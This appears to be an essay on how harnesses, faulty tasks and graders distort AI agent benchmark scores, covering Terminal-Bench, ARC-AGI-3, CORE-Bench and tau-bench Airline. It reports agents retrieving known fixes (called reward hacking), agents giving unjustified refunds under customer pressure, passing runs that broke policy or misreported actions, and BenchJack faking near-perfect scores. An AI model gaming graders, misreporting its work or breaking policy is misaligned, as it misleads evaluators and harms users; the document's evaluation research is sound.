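If a company runs an old version of a library and needs a fix that the developers have already released, the right approach is to find that fix and adapt it to the old version. A test of that skill should leave the fix where an agent can find it. But an agent that copied the merged pull request for an Ansible task has given little evidence that it can fix bugs in a company's own code that no one has fixed yet.

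Other cases are less clear. Adams and colleagues describe a Terminal-Bench task in which an agent had to recreate a program that renders images by tracing rays of light. The agent found smallpt, a well-known small program of the same kind, on its author's website. Smallpt resembled the answer but was not a direct copy. Recognizing that a new problem is like a solved one is an important engineering skill, and blocking the search would have prevented the agent from showing it.

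Jain calls every retrieval of a known fix reward hacking. That label is too broad if the instructions didn't forbid looking up fixes. Whether the agent broke a rule matters for judging its conduct, but either way, 87.1% is a misleading estimate of its ability to fix new bugs.

New tasks avoid much of this conflict. If no solution exists online, evaluators can let agents search the web as they would at work, which is one reason Jain gives for preferring benchmarks built from non-public code. This works only until somebody publishes a solution, so evaluators would have to keep writing new tasks or go back to restricting the network.

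## How the harness changes scores on Terminal-Bench and ARC-AGI-3

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 14 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro when it lost access to the internet and the projects' later history. Other parts of a harness can matter just as much, even when the agent has no way to look up the answer. The scaffold determines which tools the agent has, how much of its earlier work it remembers, and whether a malformed command ends the attempt or can be retried. The machine can run out of memory, a time limit can stop an agent that was about to finish, a grading rule can reject a correct answer, and in extreme cases the harness can give the model the answers.

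On Terminal-Bench, changing the harness lowered one model's score by 29.9 points. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another on the same day.

### Repairing Terminal-Bench 2.0

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, such as compiling old software or setting up a web server. Its builders spent an average of three hours of human review on each task and had an agent look for ways to cheat. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Gabor describes a further check in which Claude Opus 4.5 rated how well each task's tests covered its instructions. Gabor reviewed the 15 tasks with the lowest ratings, rejected two of the reported flaws and couldn't judge three. In one of the faulty tasks, the agent has to recover lost changes to a website and merge them back. The finished files were in a folder the agent could see, and the tests didn't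 check whether the agent had merged the changes.

Gabor suggested a version 2.1 that would fix only the faulty tasks, and the 2026 audit in *Benchmarks as Software* led to that version. The audit found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks, some of which had more than one. In 16 tasks, the instructions and the tests conflicted. Twelve depended on something outside the task, such as a software package or a website, that had changed since release. Eight allowed too little time, memory or processing power.

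The repairs had very uneven effects. Pass rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to over 50%, mostly because the old tests had been rejecting valid solutions. Averaged over the benchmark's 89 tasks, the changes in the 28 repaired tasks amount to a gain of about 4 points, 3.4 of which come from those five. Some pass rates fell. In a document-formatting task, a broken environment had left the grader with nothing to compare answers against, so it accepted bad ones. The repair lowered that task's pass rate from 53% to 37%.

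Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, had already released its own corrected version. Where a task's instructions didn't match its test, Z.ai changed the instructions to state what the test checked, which can reveal part of the solution. Version 2.1 more often changes the test to accept any correct answer. Z.ai also adapted the environments to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had been crashing because a standard software package was missing. Z.ai reports that the environment fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

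### Why the ranking held up and the scores did not

The audit ran 19 agents on both versions. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that scores rose by up to 12 points while the ranking stayed much the same, with a Spearman correlation of 0.958. This statistic ignores the scores and compares only the ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of agents and d is the number of places an agent moved. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give about 0, and a complete reversal gives −1. With 19 agents, 0.958 means the squared values of d add up to 48. For example, the sum would be 48 if twelve agents moved two places each and the other seven stayed put. The largest actual move was three places.

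A correlation of ranks can be high even if every score was wrong. If three agents go from 40%, 60% and 80% to 44%, 72% and 84%, the correlation is exactly 1, although the middle score was 12 points too low. Something similar happened on Terminal-Bench. The line that best fits the 19 pairs of scores is

new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score

so an agent that had scored 60% would typically score 64.5%. A gain that nearly everyone shares doesn't change the order. The gains also tended to favour agents that were already ahead, because 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard ones that weak agents rarely solve in any version. The two weakest agents, both below 40%, actually lost a little.

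The agents' models also ranged from small open ones to the leading commercial ones, so most pairs of agents were too far apart for a few points to reverse their order. The correlation is much weaker evidence that closely ranked agents keep their order. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, for example, gained over 7 points more than the line predicts and climbed three places. The choice of tasks also adds some uncertainty. Resampling them gives a 95% range of 0.881 to 0.979 for the correlation, and at the lower end the squared changes in rank would add up to almost three times as much.

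We can therefore still trust the old leaderboard's broad order. But a claim such as "this agent can do 60% of these tasks", or a decision based on whether an agent has crossed a threshold, requires scores from the repaired version.

### What a time limit measures

Terminus-2 is a plain scaffold that was made for Terminal-Bench and can run any model, while Codex is OpenAI's own scaffold. At the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower in Terminus-2 than in Codex, and GPT-5.4 mini scored about 30 points lower. When the auditors allowed up to 32 times the usual time, the gap disappeared for GPT-5.4 and shrank to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini.

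So most of the difference between the two scaffolds came from speed. In Terminus-2, the models were often on course to solve the task when time ran out. On version 2.1, more than half of all failed attempts ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code. A short time limit therefore fails slow agents that could have solved the task.

The people who wrote the tasks based the time limits on their own use of resources, and there is no reason to think a buyer would choose the same limits. Speed still matters, since few buyers would wait 32 times as long for a result. An evaluator who reports scores at several time limits lets buyers pick the relevant one.

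Small open models, including Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 31B, solved more tasks as the time limit rose but levelled off well below the leading models. Their remaining failures probably reflect limited ability rather than too little time, at least in this scaffold.

A time limit also makes the score depend on how busy the model's servers are. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) mentions that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because the models respond more slowly at busy times. Anthropic hasn't measured this effect properly.

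### What a bigger machine adds

Anthropic measured the effect of machine resources after noticing that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but killed any container that exceeded it, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system allowed containers to exceed it briefly.

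Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks with six different resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit at all.

| Change in resources | Container errors | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| From strict enforcement to 3 times the recommended amount | Fell from 5.8% to 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| From 3 times the recommended amount to no limit | Fell from 2.1% to 0.5% | Rose by almost 4 points |
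| From strict enforcement to no limit | Fell from 5.8% to 0.5% | Rose by 6 points (p < 0.01) |

Increasing resources to three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes in runs that would mostly have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose by more than twice as much as errors fell. Even if every run saved from crashing had succeeded, over 2 points of the increase must have come from runs that would not have crashed. More memory let agents use methods that were impossible before.

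One task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a large set of Python data-science packages, which uses up the memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed on a small machine. Both approaches are valid, but which one passes depends on the memory limit.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Five times the memory added 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. The Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method to set the time, processors and memory for version 4.0, which they say has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0.

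Evaluators also have to decide how to count runs disrupted by infrastructure problems. When the Terminal-Bench auditors studied why agents failed, they left out about 27% of the attempts because of problems such as login errors, interrupted services and crashed containers. Counting these attempts as failures would make the score depend on the reliability of the infrastructure as well as the agent's performance.

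### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. A score reflects how few actions the agent needs compared with people who completed the same level, so a score of 62.7% isn't simply the share of games solved. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, reports results from two harnesses.

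The Standard harness gives every developer's models the same minimal interface. The model receives all the information it needs to solve the game and selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing long conversations. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary.

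ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

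The two headline scores come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness, by margins ranging from 36 points at "max" to over 80 at "low". Runs with the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 with the Standard harness. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter, presumably because it didn't have to repeat earlier reasoning.

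OpenAI had described this problem in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model still had its recent moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Keeping the reasoning and adding compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

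This might explain why Astra scored higher in the Standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little. A model with private reasoning switched off has to reason in visible text, which the harness can keep. But ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the result could partly be luck.

### Like-for-like or best achievable?

ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models from different developers, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Astra's Standard score was far higher than that of Claude Opus 5, which had set the previous record of 30.2% six weeks earlier. ARC Prize had tested Opus 5 only at "high" effort (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026), so the closest comparison is with Astra's 54.8%.

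But the same interface disadvantages some models more than others. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning still in context, so discarding that reasoning hurts them more than it would hurt a model trained to write fuller notes.

The 99.9% is better evidence of what Astra can do for a customer, who can use the same features. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted this use of general settings in comments reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He distinguished them from harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when developers use different settings, but thought it acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

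Chollet's distinction matters because a harness can contain the solution strategy. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game with a hand-crafted harness and zero on an unfamiliar game. The first score mostly reflects the harness builders' skill. Keeping a model's own reasoning is different because the model still has to discover the rules.

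Both of Astra's scores are legitimate, but each should be compared only with scores from the same harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, so about 55 of the 92 points between the two published figures came with the new model, and the other 37 came with the new harness and a different effort level.

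Readers can easily repeat the mistake because ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in the same column. By November 2026 that column also listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and GPT-6.2 at 100%, which leaves almost no room to rank the leaders.

### When a shared scaffold hides progress

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce scientific papers. Its creators also run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which they founded partly to compare models in the same scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in their scaffold, CORE-Agent. Their article *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the model scored 78% when Nicholas Carlini later ran it in a scaffold based on Claude Code.

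Carlini also found grading errors. The makers had set the range of acceptable answers by running each paper's code three times. If all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error. Other questions had more than one valid interpretation. The makers checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand, accepted them on eight tasks, and removed a ninth task whose data was no longer online. These corrections raised the score to 95%, adding 17 points to the 36 gained from the new scaffold.

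These grading errors mattered little when the benchmark was new and the best agent scored around 20%, because few agents got far enough to give a correct answer that the grader rejected. On Terminal-Bench, too, the weakest agents gained nothing from the repairs. Even graders that worked well at first therefore need checking again as agents improve.

A fairly obvious response would be to estimate how much a scaffold adds and subtract it from every score. The CORE-Bench results before the grading was corrected show why that fails:

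| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score by 36 points but lowered Opus 4.1's by 9. Opus 4.5 scored lower than Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent but far higher in Claude Code. The makers suggest two possible explanations but don't know which is right: Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may help weaker models and get in the way of stronger ones.

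Most of these scores come from one run each, according to the leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard*. The percentages imply 45 tasks, so the 9-point difference for Opus 4.1 is four tasks and might be chance. The 36-point difference for Opus 4.5 is 16 tasks, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The 95% also isn't comparable with the other agents' scores, which still come from the old grading.

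### Separating the model from the harness

Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists GPT-5.5 in Codex at 83.2% ± 2.2 and Claude Fable 5 in Terminus-2 at 80.5% ± 2.3. Both the model and the scaffold differ, so GPT-5.5's 2.7-point lead may not be due to the model alone.

The most useful extra test is GPT-5.5 in Terminus-2. Suppose, for illustration, that it scores 78.0%. Then we can split the difference into two parts:

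effect of the scaffold on GPT-5.5 = 83.2 − 78.0 = 5.2 points

difference between the models in Terminus-2 = 78.0 − 80.5 = −2.5 points

In this example, Fable 5 scores higher when both models use the same scaffold, and GPT-5.5 leads in the published scores only because Codex raises its score by more than that gap. Running Fable 5 in Codex, if technically possible, would show whether Codex helps both models equally. The CORE-Bench results are a good reason not to assume it does. Repeating the Terminus-2 runs with a longer time limit would show how much of the 5.2-point difference is due to speed. All the runs should use the same machine settings.

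Someone choosing a product may not care how the harness affects scores and can compare each model in its developer's own harness. Snorkel AI reports a score of 83.8% ± 2.3 for Fable 5 in Claude Code, 0.6 points ahead of GPT-5.5 in Codex.

The error bars make both gaps doubtful. If the margins are 95% intervals and the errors are independent, the margin on the 2.7-point gap is √(2.2² + 2.3²), or about 3.2 points, so the true difference could be zero. If the margins are standard errors, the evidence is even weaker.

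Repeated runs reduce the part of this uncertainty that comes from luck. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two scaffolds. A single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen. The variation remained even at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model always choose its most likely output.

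We can estimate how many runs a comparison needs. If an agent attempts each of N tasks k times and succeeds on a given task with probability p, the standard error of its average score from luck alone is

√(Σ p(1 − p) ÷ k) ÷ N

Tasks that an agent always or never solves add nothing to the sum. Suppose each agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 tasks and always or never solves the other 69. The sum is then 20 × 0.25, or 5. The standard error is 2.5 points for one run and 1.1 points for the average of five runs.

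These calculations only account for random variation between runs on these 89 tasks. More runs can't show how the agents would do on a different set of 89, and they don't correct for a bad setup. If the time limit is too short, even the average of a hundred runs will understate what the agents can do. Spreading the runs over several days, as Anthropic recommends, does at least average out the effect of slow servers.

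Under the same assumptions, each agent would need about seven runs for the 2.7-point gap to be twice its standard error. The 0.6-point gap would require about 140 runs per agent, and even then a moderate difference in memory between the two machines could reverse it.

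## What reading the logs of τ-bench Airline showed

Averaging over more runs makes a score more precise, but it doesn't show whether an agent succeeds every time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to measure this. The benchmark comes from Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, and has two sets of tasks, one in an online shop and one at an airline.

The airline tasks produced both false passes and false failures. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the tasks, and half of the tasks have faults, which mostly cause correct work to be marked as a failure.

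### A customer, a database and a policy

The 50 airline tasks use an invented database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has 13 tools, six of which change the data. It also gets a policy on matters such as refunds, baggage allowances and payment methods. The software blocks some violations of the policy, such as charging a card that isn't on the customer's profile. It doesn't block most others, such as charging for the wrong number of bags, so the agent has to apply those rules itself.

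Another language model plays the customer. It follows instructions, hidden from the agent, about who the customer is and what they want. In one task, the customer asks to change a basic economy flight. The policy doesn't allow that, so the agent has to refuse and suggest cancelling and rebooking instead. When the simulated customer ends the conversation, the harness calculates

reward = database check × information check

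Each check gives 0 or 1. The agent passes the database check if the final database is identical to the one the correct actions would have produced. It passes the information check if its messages contain every required item, such as a price. Many tasks have no required items.

This kind of grading is fast and needs no human judges, but it works only if each task has exactly one right outcome. To ensure this, Yao and colleagues repeatedly ran an agent on each task, read what happened and reworded the customer's instructions. They also ran every shop task more than 40 times and examined the ones the agent rarely or never solved, but they don't report doing this for the airline tasks.

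### Estimating pass^k

Suppose that an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. The estimate of pass^k for that task is

C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The benchmark's pass^k is the mean of this fraction over all tasks. For a task with 9 successes in 10 runs, pass^5 is

C(9, 5) ÷ C(10, 5) = 126 ÷ 252 = 0.5

The fraction is the chance that five runs picked at random from the ten all succeeded. A random pick of five leaves out the single failure half the time.

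Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power, which gives 0.9⁵, or 0.59, is a shortcut that produces too high an estimate on average. Observed rates are sometimes above the true rate and sometimes below it, and the fifth power magnifies the errors above it more than those below.

Programmers often use a different measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In the example, pass@5 is 100%, because any five of the ten runs include a success. Pass@k makes sense when someone can test several attempts and keep one that works, but an airline can't do that with ticket refunds.

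On the shop tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of runs, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others much less often.

### The agent that does nothing

Customers in τ-bench often ask for things that the policy forbids. If the right response is to refuse, the correct final database is the original one. An agent that ends the conversation without saying anything then passes, unless the task also lists required information. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent would pass 38% of the airline tasks (19 out of 50) and 6% of the shop tasks. GPT-4o, the best model in the original study, scored 35.2% on the airline tasks.

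The do-nothing agent behaves the same way in every run, so its pass^k is 38% for every k. Other agents' scores fall as k rises. The 13 agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied in 2026 averaged a pass^5 of 20.8%, just over half the do-nothing agent's score. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its score fell to 10.8%, presumably because it granted many requests that it should have refused.

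Zhu and colleagues also describe an agent that outputs the entire database. It scores 40% on the airline tasks because it passes one more task, in which the required information is text copied from the database.

An agent may still deserve the 38 points that a do-nothing agent would score. One that looks up the booking, checks the fare rules and explains why it can't give a refund should pass. But an agent that crashed could also pass the same task. Reporting separate scores for tasks that require a refusal and tasks that require a change would make the difference obvious, since the do-nothing agent would fail every task that requires a change.

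The benchmark's successor, τ²-bench, makes such a split easy. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a paper on checking agents' actions against a policy, counts 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench that require a refusal and 26 that require a change. τ²-bench also adds checks written in ordinary language to the database check, which could catch a silent agent if they require it to explain the refusal.

### How the log study found faulty tasks

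Kirgis and colleagues use τ-bench Airline to demonstrate four principles for studying logs. Their 13 agents combined a simple tool-calling scaffold with models that included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

An evaluator should first choose what to validate, because that determines how much evidence is needed. Someone looking for agents that delete databases needs only a few confirmed cases and should worry most about missing one. But when estimating how far faulty tasks lower a score, labelling a sound task as faulty is as serious an error as missing a faulty one. Kirgis and colleagues asked whether τ-bench scores understate what agents can do and whether a good score predicts good customer service.

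The next principle is to check that the log is complete enough to answer the question. To decide whether an agent deserved to fail, a reader needs the policy, the whole conversation, the tool results and the answer key. Without the policy, a correct refusal can look unhelpful.

The third principle is to write a rubric, a set of instructions for labelling logs, and test the labels against human judgement. Kirgis and colleagues started with logs from tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks that more capable agents failed relatively more often. The second group is suspicious because a better agent shouldn't usually do worse. They used these logs to refine the rubric, then gave it to two LLM judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A judge could call a task faulty only if the agent had followed the policy and reasonably done what the customer asked, and a fault in the task best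 explained the failure. The judge also had to cite evidence from the log.

The judges saw the agent's instructions, its log, its submission and the answer key. The study's main text says they didn't see whether the run had passed, but its appendix says they received failed runs and that the rubric's first step was to check that the run had failed. So the judges knew, or could easily work out, that the grader had rejected the agent's work. This may have encouraged them to look for excuses, although they could have identified most failures from the answer key anyway.

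Together the judges flagged 39 of the 50 tasks. The researchers then checked every task by hand and confirmed 25.

| Kind of fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key conflicts with the policy | 9 | The key includes cancelling a basic economy booking that doesn't meet the policy's conditions |
| The customer's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The instructions mention a "wasted" certificate without defining it |
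| The database, a tool or the grader has an error | 8 | The tool for upgrading a cabin changes only the price |

Conflicts between the policy and the answer key are particularly harmful because an agent that follows the policy fails, while one that breaks it to match the answer key passes. This could explain why better agents did worse on some tasks.

The human check wasn't fully independent of the judges. The researchers did it after the judges had labeled the tasks, and all 25 tasks they confirmed were among the 39 the judges had flagged. Either the judges missed nothing or the researchers looked harder at flagged tasks. The principle also requires testing a rubric on cases that nobody used to write it. With only 50 tasks, Kirgis and colleagues compared the judges with human labels on the same tasks that had shaped the rubric.

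Better evidence comes from a team at Amazon, which had already audited the same tasks. Kirgis and colleagues learned of this audit only after finishing theirs. The Amazon team flagged 24 tasks, and the two teams agreed on 41 of the 50: 20 that both considered faulty and 21 that neither did. By chance they would have agreed on about 25. The overlap is good evidence that many of the faults are real, but even careful people disagreed about nearly a fifth of the tasks. (The checklist of Zhu and colleagues had credited τ-bench with verified answers and solvable tasks, based on its makers' account of their manual checks.)

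The last principle is to relate the labels to outcomes. For example, if agents try to cheat only in runs that fail anyway, cheating isn't inflating the score. An evaluator can calculate a risk ratio, which is the success rate of runs with the label divided by the success rate of runs without it. But the ratio alone doesn't show causation, so for causal claims Kirgis and colleagues recommend an experiment or something close to one.

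### Did the faults really cut scores in half?

When Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 faulty tasks, average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They conclude that the original benchmark understated the agents' capability by nearly half.

We can work out how the agents did on the tasks that were removed:

pass^5 on removed tasks = (50 × 20.8% − 25 × 40.0%) ÷ 25 = 1.6%

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of the same benchmark, ran each task five times. An agent's pass^5 on a single task is therefore 1 if all five runs succeeded and 0 otherwise. The 13 agents and the 25 faulty tasks that were removed make 325 combinations, and agents succeeded in all five runs in about five of them. On the sound tasks, they did so in about 130 of 325 combinations.

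We would expect the rise from 20.8% to 40.0% whether the removed tasks were broken or merely hard, because the search started with tasks that agents nearly always failed. If a fair exam had 25 questions that nobody could answer and 25 that 40% of students got right, removing the first 25 would double the average score from 20% to 40%. Removing half of the tasks can at most double the average, so the rise mainly shows that agents almost never passed the removed tasks consistently.

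The evidence that the tasks were unfair is the faults in them. Anyone with the files can check faults such as a passenger's date of birth that differs between the answer key and the database. Whether an instruction is ambiguous depends more on judgement.

If we remove only the 20 tasks that both teams considered faulty, the other five return to the benchmark. Agents can't have passed those five more times than they passed all 25 originally removed tasks combined, so average pass^5 on the remaining 30 tasks would be between 33% and 35%. That is still a large increase, but about a third smaller than the rise to 40.0%.

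Removing a task also can't show how agents would do on a fair version of it. The claim that scores understated capability by half depends on the 25 faulty tasks being about as easy, once repaired, as the 25 sound ones. Some may be harder even without the fault. The Terminal-Bench auditors dealt with this by repairing tasks and rerunning the agents, which would settle the question here too.

Rabanser and colleagues compared the full benchmark with the 26 tasks the Amazon team had considered sound. On those 26 tasks, all agents were more accurate, and their confidence matched their results more closely. An agent that solves a task and says it is confident looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

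Consistency didn't reliably improve, possibly because of how Rabanser and colleagues measure it. If p is an agent's success rate on a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. Agents therefore get a perfect consistency score on a broken task that nobody can pass, and removing that task can lower their overall consistency scores.

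### Customers who keep pushing

The second question was whether a good score predicts good customer service. Real customers sometimes push an agent to break the rules, and so do the simulated customers in 13 of the 25 sound tasks. Kirgis and colleagues used an LLM judge to find runs in which the agent gave in to this pressure and granted an unjustified credit, refund or upgrade. The judge counted a run only if a clear rule forbade the action and the customer had argued for an exception before the agent gave in.

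GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly the same pass^5, but customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the policy about four times as often.

An unjustified refund changes the database, so the grader should already fail these runs. Two agents can still get the same score if one fails by giving money away and the other by calculating a price wrongly or not finishing a booking. The pass^5 measure also doesn't show how often an agent fails. If customers persuade one agent to give an unjustified refund in one run out of five on every task, and another agent in four runs out of five, both have a pass^5 of zero.

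An airline would want to know about this difference, since an agent that refunds anyone who insists could be expensive. Kirgis and colleagues go further, saying that some agents would probably "degrade catastrophically" with adversarial users. The evidence for that is thinner, because each agent's rate is based on only 65 conversations, five for each of 13 situations, and they report no comparison with human labels for this rubric. Pushy customers already appear in more than half of the sound tasks, which may be more often than an airline would meet them. But customers who learn that an agent gives in could start pushing much more.

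### Successes that broke the rules

Persuasion mostly shows up in failed runs, but an agent can also behave badly in a run that passes. Yao and colleagues noted from the start that an agent could process a return without getting the explicit customer confirmation that the policy requires and still pass.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often this happens. They had GPT-5 judge successful runs by three agents on τ-bench. A success counted only if the agent had followed the policy, described it correctly, done what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. Between 27% and 78% of successes failed at least one of these conditions, depending on the agent and the set of tasks. The airline results were:

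| Agent | Success rate | Success rate with all conditions met | pass^4 | pass^4 with all conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

On the shop tasks, the stricter standard also changed the ranking. Mistral Large 3 had a higher ordinary success rate than Kimi K2 Thinking (68% vs. 61%) but a lower rate when all the conditions had to be met (16% vs. 27%).

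Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had rejected and agreed with it on about 95% of them. They don't report a similar check of the successes the judge accepted, so the judge may also have missed some violations.

The conditions differ greatly in seriousness, but failing any one disqualifies a run. GPT-5 had about 120 airline successes, and the judge rejected 32 of them (27%). The reported percentages imply 37 separate violations in those 32 runs, 13 of them actions against the policy. So at most 11% of GPT-5's successes involved a forbidden action. The other rejected runs had problems such as describing a rule wrongly or promising to do something and not doing it. Because all the rejected runs had passed the database check, none should have left an unjustified refund in the database unless the answer key was wrong.

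The logs also contained accidental successes. Sometimes the simulated customer agreed to an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent couldn't carry it out. If the action was forbidden, the database stayed correct and the agent passed, much as the do-nothing agent did.

### Are outcomes enough?

Kirgis and colleagues argue that credible evaluation requires reading logs. One of the three objections they address is that evaluators should build better benchmarks instead. They agree in principle but reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer and success becomes harder to define.

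τ-bench gives each side some support. People could have found many of the 17 faults in the answer keys, database, tools and grader without any agent logs, by comparing the answers with the policy and running the reference actions. The logs mainly showed them where to look. But a simulated customer who confuses the direction of a flight, as happened in one task, is much harder to anticipate. Someone has to read the conversation.

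Another objection is that only outcomes matter. An agent that succeeds in an unexpected way has still succeeded, and evaluators can test for dangerous behaviour separately. Kirgis and colleagues reply that this confuses evaluation with deployment, because an evaluation should show whether the agent would still succeed after a small change in the scaffold or the environment.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as an outcome. If an agent invents a rule and the customer gives up a valid claim because of it, that is a bad outcome the database check can't detect. A grader that checked what the agent told the customer would catch it without judging the agent's method. An outcome check can't catch the accidental successes, because the database was correct and only the sequence of messages shows that the agent was about to break a rule.

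In practice, evaluators may worry most that LLM judges will reintroduce the same errors when they read logs, and at considerable expense. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one specific behaviour in a finished log is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model can be a poor agent and still be useful for reading logs. They also argue that a judge needs to read each log only a few times, and that reading a few logs closely is worth more than additional runs.

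The case study supports using judges to find suspicious tasks, but not to make the final decision. Removing every flagged task without a human check would have left only 11 of the 50. Such mistakes also tend to raise scores, because removing hard tasks that a judge wrongly calls faulty makes the benchmark easier. The human check was manageable because the researchers had to decide about 50 tasks rather than the 3,250 conversations that 13 agents would produce in five runs of each task. An evaluator who wants to label individual runs, for example to find those in which an agent cheated, can't reduce the work this way.

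## BenchJack and near-perfect scores without solved tasks

Reading logs reveals a benchmark's faults only after agents have attempted its tasks. Two studies instead looked for faults in the benchmarks' code and task files. Zhu and colleagues checked ten benchmarks by hand and found problems in all of them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) automated the search with a tool called BenchJack, whose attacks got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving a single task. This shows that the scores are easy to fake, but it isn't evidence that anyone had faked them.

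### Checking benchmarks by hand

Zhu and colleagues wrote their Agentic Benchmark Checklist after studying 17 benchmarks that leading AI developers used or that had won academic awards. The checks on task validity cover the agent's tools, its environment and the tasks. For example, each run should start without leftovers from the last one, and the agent should not be able to access the answers. Ideally, the benchmark's makers also supply a program that solves every task, to prove that they can be solved.

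The checks on outcome validity depend on the kind of grader. If a grader searches an answer for certain words, an agent shouldn't be able to pass by listing every possible answer. Tests of code should cover edge cases, and there should be evidence that an LLM judge agrees with people. The remaining checks concern reporting, such as whether the benchmark's makers publish the uncertainty in their scores, known flaws, and the score of a trivial agent, like the one that does nothing on τ-bench.

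Of the ten benchmarks, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

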